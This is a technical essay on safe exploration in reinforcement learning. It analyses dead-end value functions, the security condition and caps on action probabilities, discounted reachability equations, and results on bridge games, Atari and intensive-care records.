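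An end component is a set of states in which the agent can travel from any state to any other and can remain forever. The single state in the example is one, because the agent can keep choosing "wait". *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to handle these loops, which is to merge each of the largest end components into one state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. In the example only "leap" remains, so the Bellman equation becomes V = −0.5, which has one solution. If waiting forever should count as survival, we can add an action worth 0 for staying put, and the equation becomes V = max(0, −0.5) = 0, which also has one solution.

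*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* uses a different order of steps to compute the highest probability of reaching a goal. Its algorithm runs value iteration until the values stop changing, then checks whether the actions that look best form a trap. If they do, it corrects the values and runs value iteration again. The paper states that this reaches the right answer from any starting values.

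Even when the solution is unique, value iteration can stop too early. Consider a dead-end in which the agent fails with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The exact value is −1. Starting from 0, value iteration gives −0.001 after the first sweep and −0.001999 after the second. A program that stops when the values change by less than 0.001 would report a 0.2% risk after the second sweep, although failure is certain.

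Interval iteration prevents this by running two tables at once. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes the method for probabilities, with one table starting at the lowest possible values and the other at the highest. For Q_D, those are −1 and 0. The exact value always lies between the two tables, so the gap between them bounds the error. In the slow dead-end, the lower table is still at −1 after two sweeps and the upper one has only reached −0.002, so the program continues. In the wait-or-leap example, the tables would settle at −0.5 and 0 and never meet, so the program has to merge the end components first.

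The method can be slow. On one example in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, each needed about 300,000 iterations. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of states, even if the agent has no choices. Reinforcement learning faces a more basic obstacle, because finding end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, and an agent that learns from experience or hospital records has data only on those that have occurred.

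### Bellman equations for safety

Robotics researchers met the same difficulty in reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure. They usually have more information than a single penalty at failure, in the form of a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has failed. The value of a state is the smallest margin reached from that state onward, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. Without a discount, the value satisfies V(s) = min( g(s), max V(s′) ), where the maximum is over the actions, and the operator on the right-hand side isn't a contraction either.

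Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version. For a problem without randomness it reads

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min( g(s), max V(s′) ).

If the discount is read as a timer, the episode stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and the agent receives its present margin. This makes the operator a contraction, but it also makes distant danger look smaller. Suppose a car is sliding towards an unavoidable crash, with a margin of 1 until the crash and −1 when it happens. The value n steps before the crash is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only for the last 68 steps. At 100 steps before the crash it is +0.27, so the car looks safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still uses a discounted equation of this kind,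 and notes that its safe set is the true one only as γ approaches 1.

Hsu and colleagues found that the error changes direction if the agent also has to reach a target. An episode that the timer stops before the agent gets there doesn't count as a success, so discounting makes success look less likely. They prove that the discounted set of winning states never includes a state from which the agent can't win, and that it grows towards the exact set as γ approaches 1.

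The two auxiliary problems for dead-ends have the same asymmetry. Discounting raises Q_D and lowers Q_R, so

discounted Q_R ≤ Q_R∗ ≤ 1 + Q_D∗ ≤ 1 + discounted Q_D.

With γ = 0.99, the dead-end 100 steps from failure gives 0 on the left and 0.63 on the right. The difference between the two is how much room the discount leaves for error.

These guarantees hold for exact values. When Hsu and colleagues trained neural networks, some states that the networks marked as winning led to failure under the learned policy. The rates of these false successes were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander.

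A more recent formulation, presented by El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states exact. It multiplies each future margin by a discount that depends on its delay before selecting the decisive one. A positive multiplier can't change a margin's sign, so an unavoidable failure keeps a negative value however far away it is. The sliding car would have a value of about −0.37 when it is 100 steps from the crash. They prove that the Bellman operator is a contraction with a single fixed point. The value still shrinks towards zero as the failure gets further away, so a network's errors can hide a distant danger more easily than a close one.

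Their proof covers systems without randomness. In these systems the exact Q_D∗ is either 0 or −1, so any negative discounted value means that failure is certain, and dead-ends would still be identifiable with an ordinary discount on Q_D. With randomness, −0.37 may again mean either a certain failure 100 steps away or a 37% risk of failure on the next step.

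## What does the security condition require, and how does the value function enforce it?

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose an action, and the limit gets tighter as the action becomes more likely to put success out of reach on the next step. This gives an agent that knows the exact dead-end values a rule for using them. The rule leaves more freedom than always taking the action with the highest Q_D∗, which would keep the agent from finding out whether the other actions are useful for its task.

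### The condition in 2019 and in 2021

Fatemi and colleagues introduced the condition in 2019 for agents that explore, which means that they try actions in order to learn what those actions lead to. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give the formula. With λ as the threshold for danger, it is

if P_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ, for every λ between 0 and 1.

(The patent application swaps λ and 1 − λ.) This version of the condition counts only dead-ends. An action that leads straight to a failure state has P_D = 0, so the condition doesn't limit it. That may be tolerable in a game, where the agent sees that it has lost a life and starts again, but not in medicine, where the failure state is the patient's death.

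In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues added immediate failure to the condition:

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

In the paper's example, a treatment has a more than 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or death, so doctors should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

The words "for every λ" are important here. If the condition held only for λ = 0.8, a policy could take an action with a 79% chance of leading to a dead-end as often as it liked. It could also take a certainly fatal action one time in five. Requiring the condition for every λ closes both gaps and reduces it to a single inequality. Let r(s, a) = P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) be the one-step risk of an action. The condition then holds for every λ exactly when

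π(s, a) ≤ 1 − r(s, a).

To see this, suppose first that the condition holds for every λ. Setting λ = r(s, a) gives the inequality. Conversely, suppose that the inequality holds. For any λ no larger than r(s, a), we have π(s, a) ≤ 1 − r(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ, as the condition requires. For any larger λ, the condition places no limit on π(s, a).

### The security cap

To apply this inequality directly, the agent would need a full model of the problem to calculate P_D and F_D, which Fatemi and colleagues say makes the condition "nearly impossible" to use as it stands. The dead-end value function gets round the problem. Their theorem states that a policy is secure if, for every state and action,

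π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D∗(s, a).

The right-hand side is the security cap. The proof follows from the decomposition −Q_D∗ = P_D + F_D + M_D. Since M_D is a probability, it can't be negative, so

1 + Q_D∗(s, a) = 1 − r(s, a) − M_D(s, a) ≤ 1 − r(s, a).

A policy that stays under the cap therefore also stays under the condition's limit. The cap enforces the condition for every value of λ, so nobody has to choose one.

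The cap is stricter than the condition by exactly M_D, the probability that the agent fails later even if it acts as safely as possible. The table applies all three limits to the earlier example. Action A leads to a dead-end with probability 0.6 and to failure with probability 0.1. Action B always leads to a state where the safest action fails with probability 0.2. Action C leads to a dead-end with probability 0.3 and to the same state as B with probability 0.5.

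| Action | 2019 limit, 1 − P_D | 2021 limit, 1 − P_D − F_D | Security cap, 1 + Q_D∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A uniform policy chooses each action with probability 1/3. This satisfies the 2019 condition but not the 2021 one, which lowers A's limit to 0.3 to account for its 10% chance of immediate failure. The cap on A is also 0.3, as it was in 2019. The cap already covered immediate failure then, although the condition did not, because every failure state gives the reward of −1.

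The proof needs only −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D, which is how Killian and colleagues state the relationship. A policy's own failure value, Q_D^π, also satisfies this inequality because it is never higher than Q_D∗. So 1 + Q_D^π is also a valid but tighter cap.

When a cap lowers an action's probability in an existing policy, the probability removed has to go to actions that still have room under their own caps. Suppose a policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and A's cap is 0.3. Cutting A to its cap removes 0.6, so the policy could then choose B with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.25, if their caps allow it. Dividing the capped probabilities (0.3, 0.05 and 0.05) by their total of 0.4 would also make them add up to 1, but it would raise A to 0.75, far above its cap.

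### Can a policy always obey the caps?

The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so a policy can satisfy the caps only if they add up to at least 1. In the example they add up to 1.7. But if a state has two actions and both have a value of −0.8, each cap is 0.2, so the total is 0.4 and no policy can satisfy both caps.

With n actions, the caps add up to n minus the sum of the values −Q_D∗. Since a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, it can obey the caps if and only if the average of −Q_D∗ over the actions is at most 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 50% for two actions, 80% for five and 96% for 25. With only one action, the threshold is zero, so even a 1% risk makes the cap impossible to obey.

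In some of these states no policy can satisfy the condition, while in others only the cap is impossible to satisfy. If both of the actions worth −0.8 lead to a dead-end with probability 0.8 and otherwise to success, the condition also limits each to 0.2, so every policy violates it. If both instead lead with certainty to a state where the safest action fails with probability 0.8, neither has any one-step risk. The condition then doesn't limit them and every policy is secure in this state, but the cap still allows only 0.2 for each.

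Small risks at each step can produce the second kind of state in long, dangerous tasks. If a task has 100 steps with five actions at each, and every action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead-end, the condition allows each action up to 95% of the time. But the smallest possible probability of failing during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Each cap at the first step is therefore about 0.006, and the five sum to about 0.03.

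Using the policy's own failure value makes the problem more common. In the three-action example, a policy that always plays badly after B has failure values of −0.7, −0.9 and −0.75. The caps are then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.65, whereas the caps from Q_D∗ add up to well over 1.

If transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action in a state always leads to the same next state, the caps from Q_D∗ add up to at least 1 in every state that isn't a dead-end. In such a state, some policy has a nonzero chance of avoiding failure. Only the policy's own choices can be random, so at least one sequence of actions must avoid failure, and an agent that follows it is certain to do so. The first action in that sequence therefore has a value of 0 and a cap of 1, which brings the total to at least 1. Caps from a policy's own failure value can still add up to less than 1, because the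 policy may choose badly later on.

In deterministic problems, the cap from Q_D∗ also gives complete protection. Every action has a value of either 0 or −1, so the cap rules out fatal actions and doesn't restrict the others. A secure policy that starts outside the dead-ends never enters one and never fails.

With randomness, the claims made for the method in 2019 need a qualification. Fatemi and colleagues write in their abstract that the value function can cap "any" exploration policy and is guaranteed to make it secure. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri build a policy from the caps by dividing each one by their sum,

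π(s, a) = (1 + Q_D(s, a)) / Σ (1 + Q_D(s, a′)),

and they use a uniform choice if every value is −1. They write that this policy, the secure random walk, guarantees the condition. Dividing by the sum does keep each probability under its cap when the sum is at least 1. In the three-action example it gives about 0.18, 0.47 and 0.35. When the sum is below 1, however, dividing by it pushes every nonzero probability above its cap. The two actions worth −0.8 get a probability of 0.5 each, and if their danger lies in the next step, the condition allows only 0.2. The patent application does not discuss this case.

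Choosing uniformly inside a dead-end also violates the condition, since every action there has a cap of 0, but the agent's choice there cannot affect the outcome. The choice can matter outside dead-ends. Suppose a state has two actions worth −0.9 and −0.5. Their caps are 0.1 and 0.5, which sum to less than 1, so the agent has to exceed at least one of them. Dividing the caps by their sum gives probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6. If the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards, it fails with probability 0.57, whereas always taking the better action would reduce this to 0.5.

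Under the 2021 theorem, any policy that obeys the cap satisfies the condition. Because this claim is conditional, it is true in every state, but where the caps add up to less than 1, it is true only because no policy can obey them.

The same theorem gives a matching condition for good actions, using the rescue value function. If π(s, a) ≥ Q_R∗(s, a), and the action leads to a rescue state or straight to success with probability at least λ, then the policy chooses it with probability at least λ. These minimum probabilities can add up to more than 1, in which case no policy can meet them all. In the example they are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and two perfectly safe actions in the same state would each require a probability of 1. Where every episode ends in either success or failure, the minimum for each action equals its cap, so a policy can satisfy both conditions only if the minimums add up to exactly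 1. Fatemi and colleagues use the rescue condition to help confirm that a treatment should be avoided.

### How safe is a secure policy?

The condition applies to one action at a time. What usually matters more is the total chance that the agent's next step will take it into a dead-end or a failure state, which is

R(s) = Σ π(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over the actions a.

If the policy is secure, each r(s, a) is at most 1 − π(s, a). Substituting this gives

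R(s) ≤ Σ π(s, a) · (1 − π(s, a)) = 1 − Σ π(s, a)².

The last expression is the chance that two independent draws from the policy give different actions. It is small when the policy nearly always picks the same action and large when it spreads its choices over many actions. For a uniform policy over n actions, it equals 1 − 1/n.

The security condition is a weak guarantee when there are many actions. In their work on intensive care, Fatemi and colleagues distinguish 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. A uniform policy chooses each treatment 4% of the time. It is therefore secure even if each treatment has a 96% chance of leading to a dead-end or to death, which leaves the patient a 4% chance of avoiding both at the next step.

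A secure policy can be almost as dangerous when a safe action is available. Suppose 24 of the treatments have a one-step risk of 96% and the other has none. The uniform policy is secure because it gives each dangerous treatment a probability of 4%, the most the condition allows. It chooses a dangerous treatment 96% of the time, so its total one-step risk is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. If there is no later risk, the caps equal the condition's limits, and dividing them by their sum gives another secure policy. This one chooses the safe treatment with a probability of 51%, which cuts the total risk to 47%. Always choosing the safe treatment is also secure and would cut the risk to zero.

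The guarantee also depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If a robot has a single action "turn left" with a one-step risk of 0.9, the condition allows it to turn left at most one time in ten. If the designer replaces this action with ten slightly different angles, each with the same risk, the condition allows a probability of 0.1 for each angle, so a secure policy may turn left every time. Ten dose levels of each drug instead of five would give 100 treatments, and a uniform policy would then be secure with a one-step risk of up to 99%.

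A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so π(s, a) = 1 for that action. The policy is therefore secure only if the action has no one-step risk. This gives strong protection where a safe action exists, but where every action carries some risk, the condition rules out all deterministic policies, including the safest one.

In a state with two actions whose one-step risks are 0.1 and 0.9, the condition limits their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. These limits add up to 1, so the only secure policy takes the dangerous action one time in ten. Its one-step risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, nearly twice the lowest possible risk of 0.1. An agent could achieve that lower risk by always taking the safer action, but it would not be secure because it would exceed the 0.9 limit.

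The cap can have this effect even where the condition doesn't. In the three-action example, always choosing B satisfies the condition, because B never leads directly to a dead-end or to failure. If the agent plays as safely as possible after choosing B, it fails with probability 0.2. But B's cap is 0.8, so an agent that obeys the caps has to choose another action at least 20% of the time. C is the safer of the other two, so the agent's lowest possible probability of failure becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

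The security condition can require an agent to choose the worse of two risky actions some of the time, so it would be a poor rule for a finished controller or for a doctor choosing between two risky treatments. This matters less for an agent that is still exploring, because it has to take other actions some of the time anyway. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri apply the cap only to the exploration policy. A separate exploitation policy takes the action with the highest estimated task value.

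### Small risks add up

The bound on R(s) covers a single step, but an agent has to get through many. *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent's chance of still being outside the dead-ends at a given step as the product of its chances of getting through each step, because it must have avoided them at every earlier step.

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps and can act carefully or carelessly at each one. The careful action has no risk. The careless action leads to a dead-end with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the next step. Since the agent can be careful from then on, the careless action has a value of −0.01, and its probability is capped at 0.99. A policy that is careless 99% of the time is therefore secure at every step. Its risk of entering a dead-end is 0.0099 at each step and 1 − 0.9901¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over the whole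 task. A policy that is always careful is also secure and never enters a dead-end.

The cap misses this because Q_D∗ assumes the safest play after the current action, so its value is the same whether the agent will be careless 99 more times or careful from then on.

If a task has no time limit, reducing the frequency of a risky action may not reduce the eventual risk at all. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) contains an example of this. The agent can repeat a risky action for as long as it stays in its starting state. Each time it takes this action, it leaves the state for good with probability 0.1, and a fraction β of these departures end in an unsafe state. A stationary policy, which uses the same probabilities at every visit, chooses the risky action with probability π each time and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability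 of ending up in the unsafe state is

0.1βπ / 0.1π = β.

The π cancels out, so the result is the same for any π above zero.

With β = 0.9, the risky action has a one-step risk of 0.09, and the security condition allows it up to 91% of the time. An agent that takes it this often leaves the starting state after about 11 steps on average. If a designer lowered the limit to 1%, the agent would stay there for about 1,000 steps on average but would still end up in the unsafe state nine times in ten.

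A different kind of policy in the same paper does reduce the risk. It makes a random choice on the first step and repeats that choice at every later visit. If it picks the risky action with probability η on the first step, it ends up in the unsafe state with probability ηβ, which is 9% when η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The agent has to remember what it chose, whereas the security condition applies to each visit to a state separately.

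The paper limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run, much as Geibel and Wysotzki did. Unlike the security condition, this limit applies directly to how often episodes fail. But a policy's total risk depends on all its later choices, so it has to be recalculated whenever the policy changes, which happens constantly during training.

### Why use the condition at all?

The security cap avoids that difficulty because Q_D∗ doesn't depend on the policy or the task reward. The same values can cap any policy for any task, as long as the failure states and transition probabilities stay the same. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri point out that an agent can combine the cap with other exploration strategies, since the cap limits only how often the agent takes an action.

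The cap also needs no model of the problem, because the agent can learn Q_D by Q-learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee by using a shield, a layer between the agent and the problem that restricts the available actions. This paper's shield adds safety information to each state, and the paper proves that it makes exploration safe and that the best policy within it is the best of all safe policies. However, to build the shield, the designer needs the problem's safety dynamics, the part of the model that determines which transitions lead to danger and how likely they are. This information isn't available in advance for a game or a patient that nobody has modelled.

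The cap is most useful for actions that are certain to be fatal. These are exactly the actions with Q_D∗ = −1, so their cap is 0 and a secure policy never takes them, whereas an agent that explores at random would keep trying them. An action with a one-step risk of 1% and no later risk has a cap of 0.99, so the agent can try it almost freely and learn what the action is good for.

In an ordinary LifeGate cell just left of the dead-end area, "right" enters the area on the next step with probability 1, and each of the other four actions does so with probability 0.4. A uniform policy therefore enters with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The security condition limits the probability of choosing "right" to 0 and that of choosing each other action to 0.6. Choosing equally among the other four actions satisfies the condition and lowers the probability of entering to 0.4. The remaining risk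 comes entirely from the drift, and no policy can reduce it on that step.

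## Does capping actions help an agent explore?

The 2019 work by Fatemi and colleagues aimed to speed up learning in tasks that have many dead-ends and whose rewards all lie far from the starting state. They call this combination the *bridge effect*. Ordinary exploration can then take so many steps that training becomes impractical.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri define the effect as occurring when, for every N above 1, an agent with a uniform policy is less likely to reach a positive reward within N steps than to enter a dead-end. Elsewhere in the patent application, they compare the chance of a dead-end with the chance of failure instead. That version would cover almost any task with slow failures, even one with a reward right next to the start.

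Suppose each cell of a bridge offers two actions, "forward", which leads to the next cell, and "off", which leads to a fall. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability crosses 11 cells once in 2¹¹ = 2,048 attempts on average, 15 cells once in 32,768, and 25 cells once in about 34 million. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes the same exponential growth for a similar cliff walk and avoids it by using a recording of one successful crossing. The agent first practises from a point just before the goal, then from one state earlier each time, so the exploration needed grows only with the square of the length. The method of Fatemi et al. doesn't need a recording, only a signal when the agent fails.

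Another common approach is to steer the agent towards states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that guarantees for such methods tend to assume the agent can get from any state to any other. A fall breaks this assumption because the agent can't get back to the bridge. A fall also passes through many rarely visited states, so a preference for novelty can lead the agent off the bridge.

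### The secure random walk

The secure random walk is the simplest policy that Fatemi and his co-authors build from the caps. With a table of values, it works as follows.

1. The agent sets Q_D to 0 for every state and action.
2. In its current state, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to 1 + Q_D. If every action has a value of −1, it chooses uniformly.
3. It takes the action and observes the task reward and the next state.
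4. It updates Q_D, using a reward of −1 if the next state is a failure state and 0 otherwise.
5. It updates its task values from the same step, using the task's own reward and discount, and returns to step 2.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call the starting value of 0 a "presumption of innocence", because no action loses probability until it has led to failure. The agent can learn a good task policy while walking at random, because Q-learning can learn from suboptimal behaviour. They prove that the task values still converge to the optimal values if the walk keeps visiting every state outside the dead-ends.

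Suppose that each cell of the two-action bridge has its own fall, with one dead-end state and one action in that state, and that the step size is 0.5. "Forward" keeps a value of 0. The table shows what happens to "off" in one cell.

| Falls from this cell | Q_D of "off" | Probability of "off" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.16 |
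| 10 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The first fall from a cell doesn't change how the agent acts there, because the agent learns only that the dead-end state below is bad. After 250 falls, ten from each of 25 cells, the agent would get across on about 77% of its attempts, compared with one in 34 million for the uniform agent. Longer falls, or falls with several actions in each state, take more episodes to learn.

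If the caps add up to less than 1, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives some actions a probability above their cap. This can't happen on the two-action bridge, where "forward" always has a cap of 1.

The caps also do nothing at the start of training. When all the values are 0, every action has a cap of 1, so the agent steps off the bridge as often as one that chooses actions uniformly at random. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri write that the security cap applies before the values have converged, but the equation behind this claim already gives every dead-end a value of −1.

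### The bridge game

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the secure random walk on a game of this kind. The agent starts at one end of a straight bridge and has to reach the other. Any step off the bridge begins a fall of random length that ends in failure.

They compared it with Q-learning under three standard exploration methods. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest task value, but picks one at random with probability ε, here 0.1. A Boltzmann agent always chooses at random but favours actions with higher task values. A count-based agent favours what it has rarely tried.

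The standard agents played on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15, and could need millions of episodes to learn a reasonable policy. The secured agent played on bridges of length 11, 15, 20 and 25, and learned the length-25 bridge in under 3,000 episodes. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say that conventional Q-learning may need tens of millions of episodes for the same result, but they ran the standard agents only up to length 15, so a figure for length 25 is an extrapolation.

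The gap is probably too large for the details of the set-up to explain, though one of them may have contributed. The secured agent receives a −1 whenever it fails, but the standard agents may have had no penalty to learn from, because the application requires only that the task reward for failure be zero or less. A stricter comparison would give the standard agents the same −1 as part of their task reward.

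In a further test at length 11, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri varied how often the agent explored. The agent used the secure random walk on a fraction ε of its steps and took the action with the highest task value on the rest. Of the values tried for ε (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the agent learned fastest at 1, when it never used its task values to choose an action.

This makes sense on a bridge, because the task values contain no information about the goal until the agent has reached it once, and the caps don't apply to greedy steps. If failure carries no penalty in the task and the agent breaks ties at random, then on the two-action bridge half of its greedy steps go over the edge. With ε = 0.2, it takes a greedy step 80% of the time, so even with perfect caps it falls with probability 0.4 in each cell. It would get across 11 cells about once in 276 attempts, whereas with ε = 1 every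 step would be capped and it would always get across.

Raising ε wouldn't have made the ε-greedy agent succeed, because at ε = 1 it becomes the uniform agent. The improvement has to come from changing how the agent explores.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to deep neural networks and compared the secure random walk with standard benchmarks on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to get past moving skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges, and rewards are far apart. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent that plays at random needs a few hundred thousand steps, on average, to reach the key in the first room, and a few million to leave that room.

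Montezuma's Revenge has both parts of the bridge effect, but success on it is weak evidence that a method explores well elsewhere. *On Bonus-Based Exploration* (2021) examined methods that give the agent a bonus for novelty. It concluded that changes in network architecture may explain recent gains on the game better than improved exploration does. It also suggested that good results on the game may have obscured the pace of progress across Atari games.

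It also isn't obvious that an agent should avoid losing lives in this game. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that scored well above the human world record of 1.2 million points. The game doesn't penalise losing a life, so one version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. If losing a life counted as a failure state, the caps would suppress these shortcuts. But this agent often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the game then stopped it from reaching the next level.

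Networks have a further problem in tasks where success is rare, because the agent has only failures to learn from until it first succeeds. Fontanari and colleagues trained a Hopper network on falls alone, and it classified every state as unsafe. If a network for Q_D did the same, every cap would be close to 0. Rescaling equally small caps gives a uniform policy, so the caps would not help the agent explore.

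### Faster learning and fewer failures

An agent that learns faster isn't necessarily safe while it learns. The secure random walk discovers dangers by failing, and at first it fails as often as a uniform agent. It reduces the total number of failures because an agent that needs 3,000 episodes can't fail more than 3,000 times. That is a large improvement in a video game, but Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also have in mind a robot that learns to walk across a table, where even a few hundred falls may be too many.

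*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) criticises most existing methods for safe exploration because they either don't guarantee safety during exploration itself or apply only to restricted problems, such as those where the transition probabilities are known. The paper's own method guarantees safety when transitions are random and their probabilities are unknown. It uses analogies between states and actions, so the agent can learn from a harmless action whether a similar, untried one is safe. The method requires such similarities to exist, whereas the secure random walk needs only the failure signal.

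Zhang and colleagues use failures from recorded data instead. Before the agent starts its task, they train a recovery policy that acts as safely as possible and a critic that estimates the risk under that policy, both on a mixture of safe and unsafe episodes. During the agent's own training, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for a proposed action is too high.

The earlier method Recovery RL estimates risk under the task policy, which is still bad at the task. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous and never practises on them. If the critic instead estimates whether an expert could still bring the car back, the learner can keep practising. Zhang and colleagues prove that their criterion allows every policy that Recovery RL's allows, and they report better performance with fewer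 safety violations than competing methods on continuous control tasks. They keep the critic fixed during training, so the agent cannot correct any errors it learned from the recorded data.

An agent can also stop failing and still not learn its task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent without caps in a grid world called LavaCrossing, where it has to find an opening in a line of lava. In the first 50,000 steps of training, 61% of episodes ended in death. By the end of training, 1.8% ended in death and 22% ran out of time. When the agent always took its preferred action, it never died, but it timed out in 38% of episodes, always because it was moving in a loop. Caps could have reduced the early deaths, but they wouldn't have indicated where the opening was.

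Caps work unusually well on a bridge because ruling out the fatal actions leaves almost nothing except moving forward. If the agent can also step back, it walks randomly along a line and takes about 25² = 625 steps to cross 25 cells, which is slow but manageable. In a large room with one exit, the agent may wander safely for much longer, and it needs something besides the caps to guide its direction.

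Safety measures can make this kind of failure harder to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a filter may replace many different proposals with the same safe action. An engineer who doesn't compare the proposed actions with the executed ones may then believe that the agent is exploring when it isn't. The secure random walk avoids this mismatch because it draws its action directly from the rescaled caps. The method of Zhang and colleagues could hide the problem because it stores the action that the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy took over.

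### Later exploration methods

Evidence for ruling out certainly fatal actions comes from Pommerman as well as the bridge game. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) studies Pommerman, in which players try to kill each other with bombs. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, and the only nonzero reward comes at the end of the game. A player can therefore trap itself and keep moving for several steps before it dies. Gao and colleagues used a model of the game to identify actions that would surely lead to death. They removed these actions, which significantly improved learning. Removing an action has the same effect as a cap of 0, but the program identifies fatal actions from the rules of the game, without having to learn them by dying.

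The number of states and joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* says this makes it extremely challenging to estimate dead-ends directly. Its method starts with short episodes and adds a step whenever the agents' choices have been growing more decisive. The chance of still being outside the dead-ends can only fall as an episode goes on, so short episodes spend a larger share of training outside them. The method learned faster and performed better than existing ones on StarCraft battles and a predator-prey game. The paper also calls this "secure exploration", although the method doesn't cap any action. On a bridge of length 25, it would find no reward until the episodes had grown to 25 steps.

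*The Courage to Stop* (2025) presents a method that ends episodes early when they look unpromising. In a maze with a limit of 50 steps per episode, its agent avoided several dead ends and reached the target. The dead ends were blind alleys, which an agent can walk back out of if it has time. Ending episodes early saves time, but the agent doesn't learn from it which action led it into trouble.

By 2021, Fatemi and colleagues had moved from exploration to hospital records, where an agent can't try treatments to see which fail and has to learn from what doctors have already done.

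## What does a fixed threshold on the values guarantee?

A program that analyses hospital records can't control how often doctors give a treatment. It can only warn them, so Fatemi and colleagues use a fixed threshold, δ_D, to decide which values count as dangerous. If Q_D(s, a) is below δ_D, the program advises against the action, and an agent that makes its own choices never takes it. If V_D(s), the value of the best action, is below δ_D, the program flags the state as a probable dead-end.

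A cap limits an action's probability according to its value, whereas a threshold either removes the action or leaves it unrestricted. In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have values of −0.7, −0.2 and −0.4. The caps let the agent choose A up to 30% of the time, B up to 80% and C up to 60%. A threshold of −0.5 removes A and lets the agent choose B and C without limit.

A fixed threshold on the values avoids two weaknesses of the security condition's caps on action probabilities. Suppose 24 treatments each have a 96% risk on the next step and one has no risk. A policy can obey the caps and still run a 92% risk on that step, but a threshold of −0.5 leaves only the safe treatment. The caps can also force the agent to take a dangerous action. If a state has two actions with risks of 10% and 90%, the agent must take the riskier one 10% of the time under the security condition, while a threshold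 of −0.5 lets it always take the safer one.

A fixed threshold doesn't enforce the security condition. Action C leads to a dead-end with probability 0.3, so the condition limits the probability of choosing it to 70%, while a threshold of −0.5 lets the agent choose it every time. A threshold can also remove every action in a state, and the agent then needs a fallback, such as taking the action with the highest value. The two rules agree only in problems without randomness, where every exact value is 0 or −1 and any threshold in between removes the same actions as the condition.

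### The gap theorem

Fatemi and colleagues prove that some threshold separates the actions that are certain to lead to a dead-end or to failure from all the others. An action has the value −1 exactly when P_D + F_D = 1, and all other actions have higher values. If the problem has finitely many states and actions, these higher values have a minimum, −Δ, where Δ is less than 1. Any negative threshold above −1 and no higher than −Δ then works, because only the actions with value −1 fall below it.

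The published proof mistakenly defines Δ as the largest risk of any action in any state that isn't a dead-end. Such a state can still have a fatal action, like "right" in a LifeGate cell next to the dead-end area. Δ would then be 1, and there would be no gap. Excluding actions with a value of exactly −1 repairs the proof.

The gap can be extremely small. Suppose an agent has to flip 20 heads in a row and fails on the first tails. Before the first flip, its value is −(1 − 0.5²⁰), which is within a millionth of −1, even though the chance of failing on any one flip is only 0.5.

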